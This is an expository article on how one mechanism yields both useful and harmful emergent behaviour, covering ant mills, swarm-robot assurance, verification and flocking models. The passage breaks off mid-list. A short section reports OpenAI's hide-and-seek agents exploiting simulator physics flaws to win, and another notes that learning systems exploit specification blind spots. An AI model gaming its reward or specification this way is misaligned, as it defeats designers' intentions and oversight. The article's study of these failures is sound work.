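# Permitting useful emergent behaviour while excluding harmful emergent behaviour from the same mechanism

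## How the same mechanism produces wanted and harmful behaviour

A system's behaviour is emergent when it arises from interactions among the system's parts, or from learning, and nobody wrote it into any single part. Flocks of starlings and traffic jams are examples. Engineers now build systems that depend on emergent behaviour, including swarms of simple robots that coordinate without a leader, groups of AI agents that divide work among themselves, and general-purpose AI models that handle tasks without being trained for each one. The same mechanism, meaning the rule, interaction or learning process that generates the behaviour, often produces both useful and harmful results. Swarm robotics, software verification and AI safety all have methods for permitting the useful results and excluding the harmful ones.

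### Ant raids and ant mills

Army ants are a simple example of the problem. Workers of *Eciton burchelli*, a species of the American tropics, are almost blind and stay together by following pheromone, a scent that other ants have left on the ground. An ant on a trail senses the scent at the tips of both antennae and turns towards the stronger side. *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) reports that a raid organised this way can involve up to 200,000 foragers, on trail systems up to 20 metres wide and 100 metres or more long. A colony carries home more than 3,000 prey items an hour and can take over 30,000 in a single raid, which has to fit between dawn and dusk.

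Trail-following can also lead a column of ants into a circle, which biologists call an ant mill. Each ant follows the scent ahead of it, the head of the column meets the tail, and every lap strengthens the trail. According to Couzin and Franks, mills form when a moderate number of ants lose contact with the colony in a confined area, either in the laboratory or during exceptionally severe rainstorms in the field.

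There are few detailed records of ant mills. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) describes a mill in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama and discusses an older laboratory case. A much larger mill formed in British Guiana about a century ago, the morning after people had killed roughly three quarters of a colony with chemicals. The loop was 1,200 feet (about 365 metres) long, and the ants, many of them carrying eggs and larvae as if to a new nest, moved at 2 to 2¾ inches a second. At that speed a lap would take between one and a half and two hours, not the two and a half hours usually quoted.

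A mill can kill many ants without killing all of them, contrary to the popular account. A description reprinted in the New Statesman has the ants running in a dense circle until they all die from exhaustion. In British Guiana, the column circled for a day and a night and thinned out badly. The survivors then escaped through the same trail-following that had trapped them, when one exhausted ant strayed off the loop, several others followed its scent, and the remaining ants marched away into the jungle.

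Scent keeps the ants on the loop, and avoiding one another makes them all go the same way round. Couzin and Franks simulated 50 ants on a short trail whose ends join, much like a mill. The ants follow scent and turn away from any ant that comes too close. They start out facing both ways, but by chance a few more go one way than the other. Ants in the minority meet more ants head-on and so turn round more often, and the majority grows until all the ants are moving the same way. This happens only when the ants turn at an intermediate speed. If they turn too slowly, they jam, and if they turn too fast, they change direction too readily for their headings to line up.

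Couzin and Franks think milling probably reflects the ability that lets a colony choose one direction for a raid. Ants on a real raid trail also seem to have a sense of direction, because if an experimenter turns a worker round, it soon resumes its old heading without touching another ant. Outbound ants keep to the margins of the trail and returning ants to the centre, and the turning behaviour of real ants lies in the range where such lanes form and traffic flows best. Each ant in a mill is behaving normally, responding to scent and to its neighbours as it would on a productive raid.

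### Kinds of emergence, and two attitudes to it

Scientists disagree about what makes a behaviour emergent. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. Many writers add that emergent behaviour must be unpredictable, but McKenzie finds that nobody has shown unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient. This matters for safety work because an emergent behaviour can already be familiar, as ant mills have been to biologists for generations.

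Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, use a division into three kinds that goes back to the philosopher Mark Bedau:

- Nominal emergence covers wholes whose parts combine in a plain, traceable way, like the parts of a clock. In Vega and Nowzari's formal version there is no feedback between parts, so the change in each part depends only on its own state, its own input and the time.
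- Weak emergence begins where the parts respond to one another, so that the change in each depends on the state of the others. Ant mills and starling flocks belong here.
- Strong emergence would be a property of the whole that nobody could reduce to the parts even in principle. Consciousness is the usual candidate, and a disputed one.

Robot swarms fall under weak emergence, though the term has a second common meaning. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a slide deck from the research institute SRI International, Rushby explains weak emergence as behaviour that we can compute from the parts, but only by simulating the system. A feedback loop that an engineer can solve on paper would be weakly emergent for Vega and Nowzari, but not under this stricter meaning. Rushby also suspects that the word "emergent" mostly marks the limits of current theory, since a traffic jam stops looking emergent once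 a model of braking and overtaking explains it. That may be right, but an engineer who has to release a system this year can only use the theory available now.

Conventional engineers have good reason to treat emergence as a fault. They divide a system into components, verify each one, and argue from the components to the whole. Rushby describes two ways this argument can fail even when every verification was correct. First, the engineers may have overlooked a requirement, perhaps because it makes sense only for the whole system. The concept of a collision, for example, doesn't apply to a brake alone. Second, they may have overlooked an interaction. Suppose components A and B together guarantee some property P, and A and C together guarantee Q. C may still disrupt the interaction between A and B, so that P fails in the complete system even though all three components behave correctly. Rushby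 notes that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

Swarm engineers write rules for single robots, but the group behaviour they want exists only in the robots' interactions. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that emergent properties, which are bugs to fix in conventional systems, are the desired properties in swarms. The main benefit is robustness. The robots are simple and mostly interchangeable, with no fixed roles and no central controller whose failure would stop them all, so the group can reorganise itself when individual robots break. Fault tolerance of that kind is expensive in conventional systems. However, when they wrote, Winfield and colleagues knew of demonstrations but no commercial swarm in real-world use, so there is little experience to support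 claims about how swarms behave in service.

### Recognising a group behaviour

An engineer who wants to allow one group behaviour and forbid another must first be able to tell which of them is going on. Vega and Nowzari do this with markers, quantities that an observer computes from the whole system. Their running example is six agents, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and moving round it at speed 1, so that a lap takes 2π seconds. Two markers identify milling. One is the average speed of the agents. The other, which they call circliness, compares the agents' distances from the centre of the group:

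circliness = (largest distance − smallest distance) ÷ smallest distance

The group is milling if its average speed is above zero and its circliness is zero. Here the speed is 1 and every agent is at distance 1 from the centre, so the circliness is (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0 and the group is milling. It is also diffusing, which requires equal gaps between nearest neighbours. It is not aggregating, or huddling, because that requires the agents' bodies to fill the area the group encloses, and these six leave most of it empty. These measurements can change over time. In a simulation that started from random positions, circliness crossed the threshold for milling only after about 100 seconds.

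We can tell from the markers whether the agents are milling, but not why. Vega and Nowzari give four explanations that fit the same six moving dots. The dots may be points on one rigid object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, in which case nothing has emerged. They may be separate objects that an outside force moves in a circle, which is nominal emergence. They may be robots with a single crude sensor, turning one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is, which is weak emergence. Or each may run a controller designed to circle a chosen target at even spacing. Vega and Nowzari also class this last case as weak emergence, but they don't call the group a swarm because the controller already specifies the circle.

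They conclude from this that the classification depends entirely on the observer's perception and knowledge. But whether the robots have sensors is a fact about the robots, and an observer who learns it has corrected a mistake. The example does show that outward behaviour isn't always enough to identify the mechanism, a point also used in arguments that nobody can separate good emergence from bad. This matters in practice because the four systems respond differently when disturbed. A passively drifting object that is pushed outwards will circle at its new distance for ever, since nothing ties it to the rest. The robots with sensors can, under the right conditions, form the circle again.

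No marker shows whether the circle is wanted. A steady mill completes the task for robots that are supposed to surround and watch a target, but a mill with the same two numbers is a disaster for ants cut off from their nest. Whether the behaviour is wanted depends on the system's purpose and the requirements that follow from it. Intended emergence is behaviour that the builders set out to produce. If they asked only for a circle, the even spacing of the six agents is a harmless surprise, because nobody requested it and it violates no requirement. An emergent failure violates a requirement even though each part works as designed.

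### When the mechanism is learning

A person usually writes the local rule in a swarm, whereas in reinforcement learning a computer finds a rule by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. It adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation it observes. The designer chooses the reward and the environment, and the behaviour emerges from training.

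OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example, though its agents were far more limited than today's. Two teams played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when all of them were out of sight, and seekers earned it when they could see at least one hider. Using objects earned no reward in itself. The agents learned by self-play, so each team trained against opponents that were also improving. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first.

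The same training also exposed flaws in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to ride boxes across the floor to look over the barricades, because the simulation let agents propel themselves while standing on a box. Some hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls, and others to take a box and run away from the play area endlessly. These behaviours won games, so the reward favoured them just as it favoured the barricades. In this small case, a penalty for leaving the play area stopped the running without affecting the barricades, but the designers had to know about the running before they could penalise it. The corresponding process in language models is generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned to cases outside its training data.

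### What an assurer has to show

Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system meets its requirements in its intended use. An assurer is whoever has to give that confidence, whether an engineer, a company or a regulator. Computer scientists divide requirements on a system's behaviour over time into two basic kinds.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that no two robots collide. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every robot returns to its base. No finite observation can prove a violation, because a missing robot might still come back. Similarly, someone watching the ant mill in British Guiana at midnight could not have proved that the ants would never leave the loop, and some of them did leave it. Adding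 a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every robot returns within an hour" is violated as soon as the hour ends with a robot still out. Any requirement on a single run of a system is a combination of a safety part and a liveness part.

Safety properties are often easy to satisfy. For example, a swarm can avoid collisions if its robots never move. Most of a swarm's value comes from satisfying liveness properties, such as bringing prey to the nest or finishing the survey of a field, so an assurer who checks only for harm will tend to approve systems that do very little.

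The assurer cannot simply demand that the builders remove the mechanism, because ants that ignored pheromone would never form a mill but would not raid either. Milder changes can also disrupt useful behaviour. In Couzin and Franks's model, the turning rates that stop ants from falling into a common rotation also stop them from settling on a common direction along an ordinary trail. Raids and mills differ mainly in their circumstances, since a raiding column is in touch with its colony and a milling group is stranded. A useful safeguard has to act on those circumstances, or on the circle once it starts to form, while letting the ants keep following one another.

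## Stating what is wanted, what is allowed and what is forbidden

People must state what counts as harmful emergent behaviour before they can block it. Engineers can start by describing everything a conventional machine should do, but the builders of a swarm or a learning system cannot, because they rely on behaviour that nobody specified step by step. They can list the results they want and those they will not accept, but the system will also do many things that appear on neither list.

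### Unintended and harmful behaviour

Whether an unintended behaviour is harmful depends on its effects, not on what the builders had in mind. A system that relies on emergence will produce many unintended behaviours that do no damage.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AEROS*, study a swarm of robots that runs the cloakroom at a public event. The robots take guests' jackets, store them in small containers and bring them back. What they do may be intended emergence, a harmless surprise or an emergent failure, or it may be behaviour that nobody has judged yet:

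| Kind | Did the builders ask for it? | Does it violate a requirement? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended emergence | Yes | No | Jackets reach storage and return to their owners |
| Harmless surprise | No | No, and someone has checked | Robots fall into lanes, as ants do |
| Emergent failure | No | Yes | Robots in working order crowd together and block an exit |
| Not yet judged | No | Nobody knows yet | Robots drift towards the doors late in the evening |

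Blocked paths are among the hazards that Abeywickrama and colleagues identify, while the lanes and the drifting are invented examples.

A behaviour may violate no requirement simply because nobody thought to write one, so the category "not yet judged" is necessary. The hide-and-seek agents that ran off with a box, for example, broke no rule at first. A surprising behaviour can be called harmless only after someone has examined its effects, and that judgement may not hold when conditions change. The cloakroom is meant for events with 50 to 10,000 guests, and lanes that bother nobody at a small party might block a corridor at a large one.

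Intended behaviour can be harmful too. If the builders ask the robots only to return jackets as fast as possible, and they race through a crowd, they are doing what the builders asked. A search for unintended behaviour would miss this harm, because the mistake is in the request.

### Two defaults

An assurer also needs a rule for behaviour that nobody has judged. The rule could forbid whatever the builders did not specify, or permit whatever they did not forbid.

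Forbidding everything unspecified removes much of the reason for building such systems. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who could fully specify a component's ideal behaviour could use the specification as the program. People turn to AI when they want solutions they did not entirely anticipate. A strict ban would also restrict self-organisation, which *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) identifies as the source of swarms' main benefits. A swarm that regrouped around a broken robot in a way nobody had described would have to stop. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a halted robot in a crowded hall is an obstacle.

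Permitting everything that is not forbidden keeps the useful surprises, but it is safe only if the prohibitions cover every serious harm. Altmann and colleagues warn that a learning system may exploit the blind spots in its specification. The danger grows when developers combine such systems, because their blind spots can overlap, and the components may then interact in ways that no developer considered. People may discover a missing prohibition only after the harm has happened.

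The better default therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A ban on unspecified behaviour makes sense where one wrong action could kill someone, but less sense where the worst result is a misplaced jacket that somebody can find and return.

The US Department of Defense's "governable" principle refers to unintended behaviour rather than harmful behaviour. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, and its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies the principle to weapons. The department commits itself to building AI that fulfils its intended functions, can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and has "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

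The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had proposed narrower wording in 2019. Its *AI Principles* would have had systems detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption". The adopted rule is wider because unintended consequences include harmless surprises. Lieutenant General Shanahan of the department's Joint AI Center attributed most of the differences in wording to lawyers, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. But even the panel's draft called for a way to switch off systems that showed unintended behaviour of any kind.

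Read literally, the adopted principle means developers should avoid harmless surprises as well as dangerous ones. It does not ban them, however, because it requires a way to switch the system off but does not specify when anyone must use it. It also does not specify whether to judge a swarm as a whole or one machine at a time. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense*, Daniel Trusilo argues that individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable and harder to defend against. An inspector who checked each drone for departures from expected behaviour could reject the swarm for the individual unpredictability that makes it effective.

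The principles remain part of the department's policy. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the department's "Responsible AI" approach as its way of implementing them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also reports that a January 2026 strategy shifts the emphasis to speed and calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

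### Permission on condition of harmlessness

There is an alternative to both defaults, which is to permit unrequested behaviour once somebody has shown that its effects are acceptable. Aircraft certification has a proposal of this kind, the Overarching Properties, which grew out of a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a document from the US space agency NASA, explains them. A product would earn approval by having three properties:

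- Intent: the written record of what the product should do captures, correctly and completely, what the stakeholders need and the constraints they set. These constraints include any that come from regulations or from the safety assessment, which is the study of how the product could fail and how serious each failure would be.
- Correctness: the product does what the record describes, in all the normal and abnormal conditions that the developers can foresee.
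- Innocuity: anything in the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact, meaning no impact that compromises the safety assessment.

Innocuity does not oblige developers to remove unrequested features because, as Holloway explains, manufacturers often reuse an existing component when they need only some of its functions. They may leave the other functions in place if they can show that these do not compromise safety. Since the developers must supply the evidence, innocuity permits what the table calls harmless surprises but excludes any function that nobody has examined.

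The formal definition of innocuity fits emergent behaviour imperfectly, because it covers only the *parts* of the product that the record does not require. An ant mill, for example, arises entirely from parts that the colony needs. Similarly, if a swarm's robots and rules are all necessary, innocuity read literally does not apply to them, even if the robots together block an exit. The developers can address this by writing limits for the whole group into the record, which the swarm must then respect to meet the correctness requirement. Holloway's informal summary of innocuity, "do no harm", is broader and would cover the blocked exit directly.

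Holloway acknowledges that the three properties have not been conclusively shown to be sufficient for approval, and his document is not official guidance. Engineers have since tried them on a range of products. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The engineers could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real use, but they did establish innocuity, so they could argue that the network would do no harm. That would not be enough for approval under the proposal, which requires all three properties.

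### When every local specification holds

Writing limits for the whole group creates a further problem, since the builders can program only the individual agents. Altmann and colleagues describe this problem formally. Let F\* be the global specification, a true-or-false test of whether the whole system behaves as its designer wants. An agent usually has information only about its own surroundings, so the designer gives each agent *i* a local specification F*ᵢ* that it can act on. The combined local specification, F̂, holds when every agent meets its own:

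F̂ = F₁ and F₂ and … and F*ₙ*

The designer hopes that F̂ captures F\*, but F̂ is only an approximation. Altmann and colleagues use the word "emergence" for failures in which F̂ holds but F\* does not. Error also arises when a programmer or a training algorithm turns each local specification into a policy, since the policy may meet the specification only most of the time.

The system is safe if F̂ implies F\*, meaning that whenever every agent meets its local specification, the system meets the global one. The local rules can therefore be stricter than the global specification requires. This will rule out some acceptable behaviour, but it will not allow any failures.

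Altmann and colleagues built two gridworlds to show such failures. A gridworld is a simulated floor on which agents move one square at a time. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target. Some agents plan a route from a map, and others learn by reinforcement. The researchers prepared the agents separately and then put two together, much as a factory might combine robots from different vendors.

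In the first gridworld, two agents have to collect coins along a quarter circle in as few steps as possible. One agent starts equally far from two coins and may choose either. If it heads for the coin closer to the other agent, the other agent reaches that coin and every later one before it does, so it follows the other agent around and collects nothing. In an example with five coins, the chase lasted 20 steps. The chase is a failure only because the global specification requires few steps, and it would have been unexpected but harmless if the designer had required only that all the coins be collected.

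The second gridworld has two rooms with a narrow door between them, and each agent's target is in the other agent's room. The agents started at the same distance from the door, took the shortest route, and met in the doorway, where neither could pass. They stayed there until the program stopped the run after 30 steps. Either agent alone would have reached its target.

Altmann and colleagues fixed both failures by changing the task's parameters. For the planning agents, they changed the penalty for each step. In the coin world, a step in row *y* lost the agent 0.55 + 0.05*y* points instead of 1, which broke the tie in favour of the upper coin. In the two rooms, a more complicated formula lowered the penalty for one agent to go around the centre of its room, so that it reached the door after the other agent had passed through.

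The learning agents' observations had to change. In the coin world, if the other agent stood on the path to a coin, the distance to that agent now counted as a penalty for going for the coin. In the five-coin example the penalty was 4, enough to send the first agent to the upper coin instead. In the two rooms, one agent received an extra target that took it on a short detour before it approached the door.

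The five-coin example then ended with one agent collecting two coins and the other three. The researchers also generated 20 random layouts with between 2 and 12 coins. Both types of agent had shown the chasing problem in 15 of them, and the changes reduced the average number of steps by at least four. In the two rooms, all the agents now reached their targets. The learning agents took 13 steps on average and the planning agents took 16.8. The learning agents' results come from the six of ten training runs that converged.

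These repairs remove a harmful result and keep the mechanism, since each agent still looks for its own route with a low total penalty. But Altmann and colleagues had to see the failures before they could choose the repairs, and they fitted the step penalties to these particular maps. They note that the coin repair can also act too late, if the agents' paths cross only just before a coin that both want. They did not prove that the new local specifications imply the global one, so other failures may remain.

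### Requirements for the cloakroom swarm

AERoS, the process that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, starts from requirements on the whole swarm and works down to the rules for each robot. They adapted it from AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine-learning components. It has six stages, and the developers can return to an earlier one whenever they find a problem:

1. Scoping. The developers describe the swarm, its surroundings and the behaviour they expect, identify hazards, and assign safety requirements to the swarm.
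2. Safety requirements. They turn these into measurable limits and check the limits by expert review and simulation.
3. Data management. They decide what information the robots may use, which conditions to test and what to measure. Cloakroom robots, for example, may exchange data only within 5 metres of one another.
4. Modelling the emergent behaviour. They write or evolve rules for single robots and test whether the group then behaves as intended.
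5. Verification. They check the resulting behaviour against the safety requirements.
6. Deployment. They install the rules on real robots, record where reality may differ from the tests, and run trials in which they can shut down the entire swarm.

Each stage also supplies part of the argument that the developers will need when somebody decides whether the swarm may go into service.

The requirements for the cloakroom cover performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. Some of them apply to one robot at a time and others only to the group:

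| What the requirement limits | Threshold | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Speed within 3 m of a guest | Under 0.25 m/s | Each robot |
| Speed within 2 m of a trained worker | Under 0.5 m/s | Each robot |
| Weight of an object that a robot carries | Under 2 kg | Each robot |
| Time without moving, outside the delivery site | At most 100 seconds | Each robot |
| Share of robots stationary outside the delivery site | Under 10% at any time | The group |
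| Approaches within 2 m of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds, counting all robots | The group |
| Robots asking the same guest for input | One at a time | The group |
| Collisions at more than 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one a day | The group |

An inspector cannot check the 10% limit by watching one robot. A robot counts as stationary when it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. In a swarm of 50, four robots may be stationary outside the delivery site, but a fifth puts the swarm in violation, although it is doing the same thing as the other four. In a swarm of ten, one stationary robot there is too many. The limit on approaches to people also applies to the swarm as a whole. If each of 20 robots passes within 2 metres of someone once in 1,000 seconds, no robot has an unusual record, but the swarm has made 20 approaches, and 10 would violate the limit.

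The 100-second limit is less clear-cut because it applies to each robot, but whether a robot meets it can depend on the group. An observer can time a single robot, but testing it alone in an empty room would reveal little, because in service the other robots may box it in.

A local rule can guarantee some group requirements. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest limiting the robots' top speed to prevent hard collisions. If no robot exceeds 0.25 m/s, two robots cannot collide at more than 0.5 m/s, even head-on, so the local rule guarantees the global one for collisions between robots. It also slows deliveries. No equally simple rule guarantees the limit on stationary robots, because a robot can keep moving only if the others leave it room.

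Abeywickrama and colleagues also set limits for a swarm with faults, because some robots in a large group will usually be faulty. For instance, if 10% of the robots lose all communication, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10% or more. The equivalent rule for hard collisions, an increase of less than 0.1%, is difficult to apply because a swarm that meets the fault-free requirement has no hard collisions in a day, and a percentage increase on zero is undefined. A separate requirement of fewer than two hard collisions in a day of faulty operation is much easier to check.

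The evidence behind these numbers is limited. Abeywickrama and colleagues present them as examples, and chose the thresholds partly according to what was realistic for the robots. One safety engineer reviewed the list, and the team checked all but one of the requirements in a simulation of their laboratory, which measures 4 metres by 4. A guest standing in the middle of that space would be within 3 metres of every point in it, so the lower speed limit would apply everywhere. The laboratory is also very different from a hall with thousands of people. The team did not simulate the requirement that people carry devices that let the robots locate them. The speed limits probably depend on this requirement, since a robot cannot slow down for a guest it has not located.

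The list does not prescribe how the robots should arrange themselves, so lanes, clusters and other unplanned patterns are acceptable as long as the swarm stays within the limits. This preserves the benefits of self-organisation, but the list excludes only the harms it covers. The thresholds can also exclude harmless behaviour. A robot that waits 11 seconds for a group of guests to pass counts as stationary, even though waiting may be the safest thing to do.

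Abeywickrama and colleagues left several extensions for later, including a worked example of the whole process, robots that learn individually, and requirements based on ethics and regulation. Winfield and colleagues addressed the ethical governance of swarms in 2025, and further work has dealt with verifying the cloakroom swarm before deployment.

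## Finding out before deployment what can emerge

Developers have to check whether a swarm will meet the requirements they wrote for it as a whole. Inspecting single robots is not enough, so they can simulate the swarm many times, prove statements about a mathematical model of it, or run trials with real robots. Proofs give the strongest guarantee because they can cover every possible run of the model, but only trials with real robots can show whether the model is accurate.

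### One rule, several group behaviours

Physicists have studied how group behaviour depends on conditions with the Vicsek model, a very simple model of flocking from 1995. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulate particles that all move at the same constant speed in a square whose opposite edges join. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a distance of 1, including itself, and adds a random error:

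θ*ᵢ*(t + 1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ + Δθ

Here θ*ᵢ* is the direction of particle *i*, ⟨θ(t)⟩ is the average direction in its neighbourhood, and Δθ is a random angle between −η/2 and η/2, where η is the noise. At η = 0 each particle takes exactly the average direction, and at η = 2π it moves in a random direction.

Vicsek and colleagues measure the result with an order parameter, which is a marker for collective motion:

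v*ₐ* = |**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v***ₙ*| ÷ (n × v)

The numerator adds the velocities of all n particles as arrows and takes the length of the total, and v is their common speed. v*ₐ* is 1 if every particle moves the same way and close to 0 if their directions are random, because the arrows then nearly cancel. With three particles moving east and one moving west, v*ₐ* is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

The same rule gave different behaviour in three runs with 300 particles:

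| Side of the square | Particles per unit of area | Noise η | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 0.1 | Almost all particles move in one direction |
| 7 | 6.1 | 2.0 | Particles move randomly, with some correlation |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.1 | Separate groups form, each with its own direction |

Testing a single particle could not have predicted any of this, because a particle on its own has no neighbours to copy and wanders at random whatever the group would do. The order parameter can also be misleading, because groups heading in different directions can cancel out and give a value near 0, just as disorder does.

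Tests of small groups can mislead too. Vicsek and colleagues concluded from their simulations that order appears gradually as the noise falls. Chaté, Ginelli and colleagues (2007) found in *Collective motion of self-propelled particles interacting without cohesion* that the change is abrupt, and that the original simulations were too small to show it. At a density of 2, the abruptness appears only once the simulated square is about 128 units wide and holds roughly 33,000 particles. Near the transition, a large system jumps back and forth between order and disorder. This difference is serious for an engineer because a sudden loss of order may not give the warning that a gradual one does.

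Researchers are still finding new behaviour in the Vicsek model after three decades. In *Phase Diagram of the Two-Dimensional Vicsek Model*, Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026) placed a small block of particles facing the wrong way inside an orderly flock. When the noise was high enough, the block grew steadily into a region of opposing motion, while at lower noise every such disturbance died out. One of their simulations covered an area that would hold about 440 million particles. These sizes do not apply to robot swarms, which are far smaller, but a small test can miss instabilities in any system whose behaviour depends on its size.

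### What clean simulations can establish

Simulation is usually the cheapest way to test a group. Suppose a swarm fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)*ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

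p = 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million such runs. Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation, called the "rule of three", when a trial records no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The bound holds only for the conditions that the developers sampled. *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model* (Duan et al., 2026) reports a new pattern in which dense bands of particles travel in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes. It appeared in only one of 24 runs from random starting positions. If its true rate is one in 24, a researcher who did ten runs would miss it about 65% of the time and would need 71 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. But the lanes were much more common when the space was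 rectangular or the particles started in lanes. A swarm has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the shape of the space, the starting positions and everything else that the developers vary or hold fixed.

Size matters in the same way. *Metastability of Constant-Density Flocks* (2022) found that order in a simulated flock of constant density breaks down spontaneously at a rate proportional to the flock's area, because the breakdown can begin anywhere. Suppose 3,000 runs without a breakdown show that a small flock of this kind breaks down in at most 0.1% of runs. A flock with 100 times the area could then break down in up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of runs of the same length.

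A clean record also depends on what the developers looked for and for how long. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. Similarly, developers who ran 3,000 simulations but recorded only collisions would not learn whether any exits were blocked.

### Checking every run of a model

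Model checking is stronger than simulation because it covers rare runs as well as common ones. A model checker explores every state that a model can reach and either confirms that a property holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. The result is a proof about the model, and it applies to the real swarm only as far as the model is accurate.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots, a problem known as state explosion. If each robot can be in one of six states, five robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and 50 robots have about 8 × 10³⁸. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the effect on a simple model of robots that each move along their own track:

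| Robots | States | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | Under 1 second |
| 30 | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.59 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 seconds |
| 90 | Not finished | Over an hour |

A property that has been verified for 60 robots may still fail for 61. Parameterised verification treats the number of robots as a variable and proves the property for every value at once. The problem is undecidable in general, but Kouvaros and Lomuscio identified a class of systems for which it is solvable.

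Their robots on tracks belong to this class. Each robot starts at position 0 and moves forward one position at a time, and its sensor may be wrong by one position either way. It must stop at position 2, 3 or 4, so it follows the rule "stop when the sensor reads 3 or more". At position 1 the sensor reads at most 2, so the robot cannot stop too early. At position 4 the sensor reads at least 3, so the robot cannot go too far. Since no robot can push another off course, checking one robot proves the property for any number of them, but a property that relates two robots requires checking two.

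Swarms are harder because the robots do affect one another. Kouvaros and Lomuscio pointed out in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015) that ten flying robots may hold a formation that breaks down when an eleventh joins. They therefore look for an emergence threshold, a number t such that the emergent property holds in every swarm of t or more robots.

Suppose robots wander over a grid, where each may move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is, and a fire exit is two squares wide. The robots must never occupy both exit squares at once. One robot always meets this requirement, but two can violate it by wandering into the exit squares at the same time. Any larger swarm can violate it too, because two of its robots can do the same while the others stay elsewhere. The threshold is therefore two robots, and checking swarms of one and two is enough to show which swarm sizes can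 violate the requirement. An engineer who tested only one robot would wrongly conclude that no swarm can.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's procedure finds such a number automatically:

1. It builds a simplified model that follows a few robots exactly. For all the others, it records which states are occupied but not by how many robots.
2. It lists the possible behaviours of this model, and cuts off loops after enough repetitions for the property in question.
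3. It counts how many robots a swarm needs for all of these behaviours to be possible.

Once a swarm has that many robots, adding more doesn't change whether the property holds. An ordinary model checker can therefore test a swarm of exactly that size, and the result applies to all larger swarms.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simplified version of Beta, a set of rules meant to gather robots into a cluster. They used a 5 by 5 grid and asked whether every robot would eventually know that it was permanently connected to all the others. The number came out as 16, and the property fails for 16 robots, so it fails for every larger swarm too. However, this result is weak evidence about Beta itself. A robot is supposed to turn back when the number of neighbours that can still sense a lost companion falls below a limit, but the example sets that limit to 0, so under the rule as they describe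 it, no robot ever turns back.

The proof also relies on the unrealistic assumption that robots can share squares, since a grid with 25 squares could not otherwise hold arbitrarily many of them. The model therefore leaves out physical crowding, which is a main cause of blocked exits. The method handles only properties that involve a fixed number of robots at a time, so it cannot check the cloakroom's limit on the share of stationary robots, which depends on a count of the whole swarm.

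A system may provably meet a formal requirement and still not behave as intended. In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues formally required every robot to eventually stay within range of at least k others, to keep the swarm together. They noticed that a swarm could meet this requirement after splitting into separate groups of k + 1 robots.

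### Comparing models with real robots

Because each method has its own weaknesses, developers can apply several to the same swarm and compare the results. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, did this with a small version of the cloakroom. In an arena 3.7 metres square, five robots searched for three carriers, the platforms that hold guests' belongings, and took them to a deposit area. Robots could never enter the red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could enter the amber zone around it.

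The researchers studied the swarm in four ways:

- A low-fidelity simulation, with simplified physics and perfect object detection, ran 1,000 times.
- A high-fidelity simulation, with friction, realistic noise and the same code as the real robots, ran 10 times.
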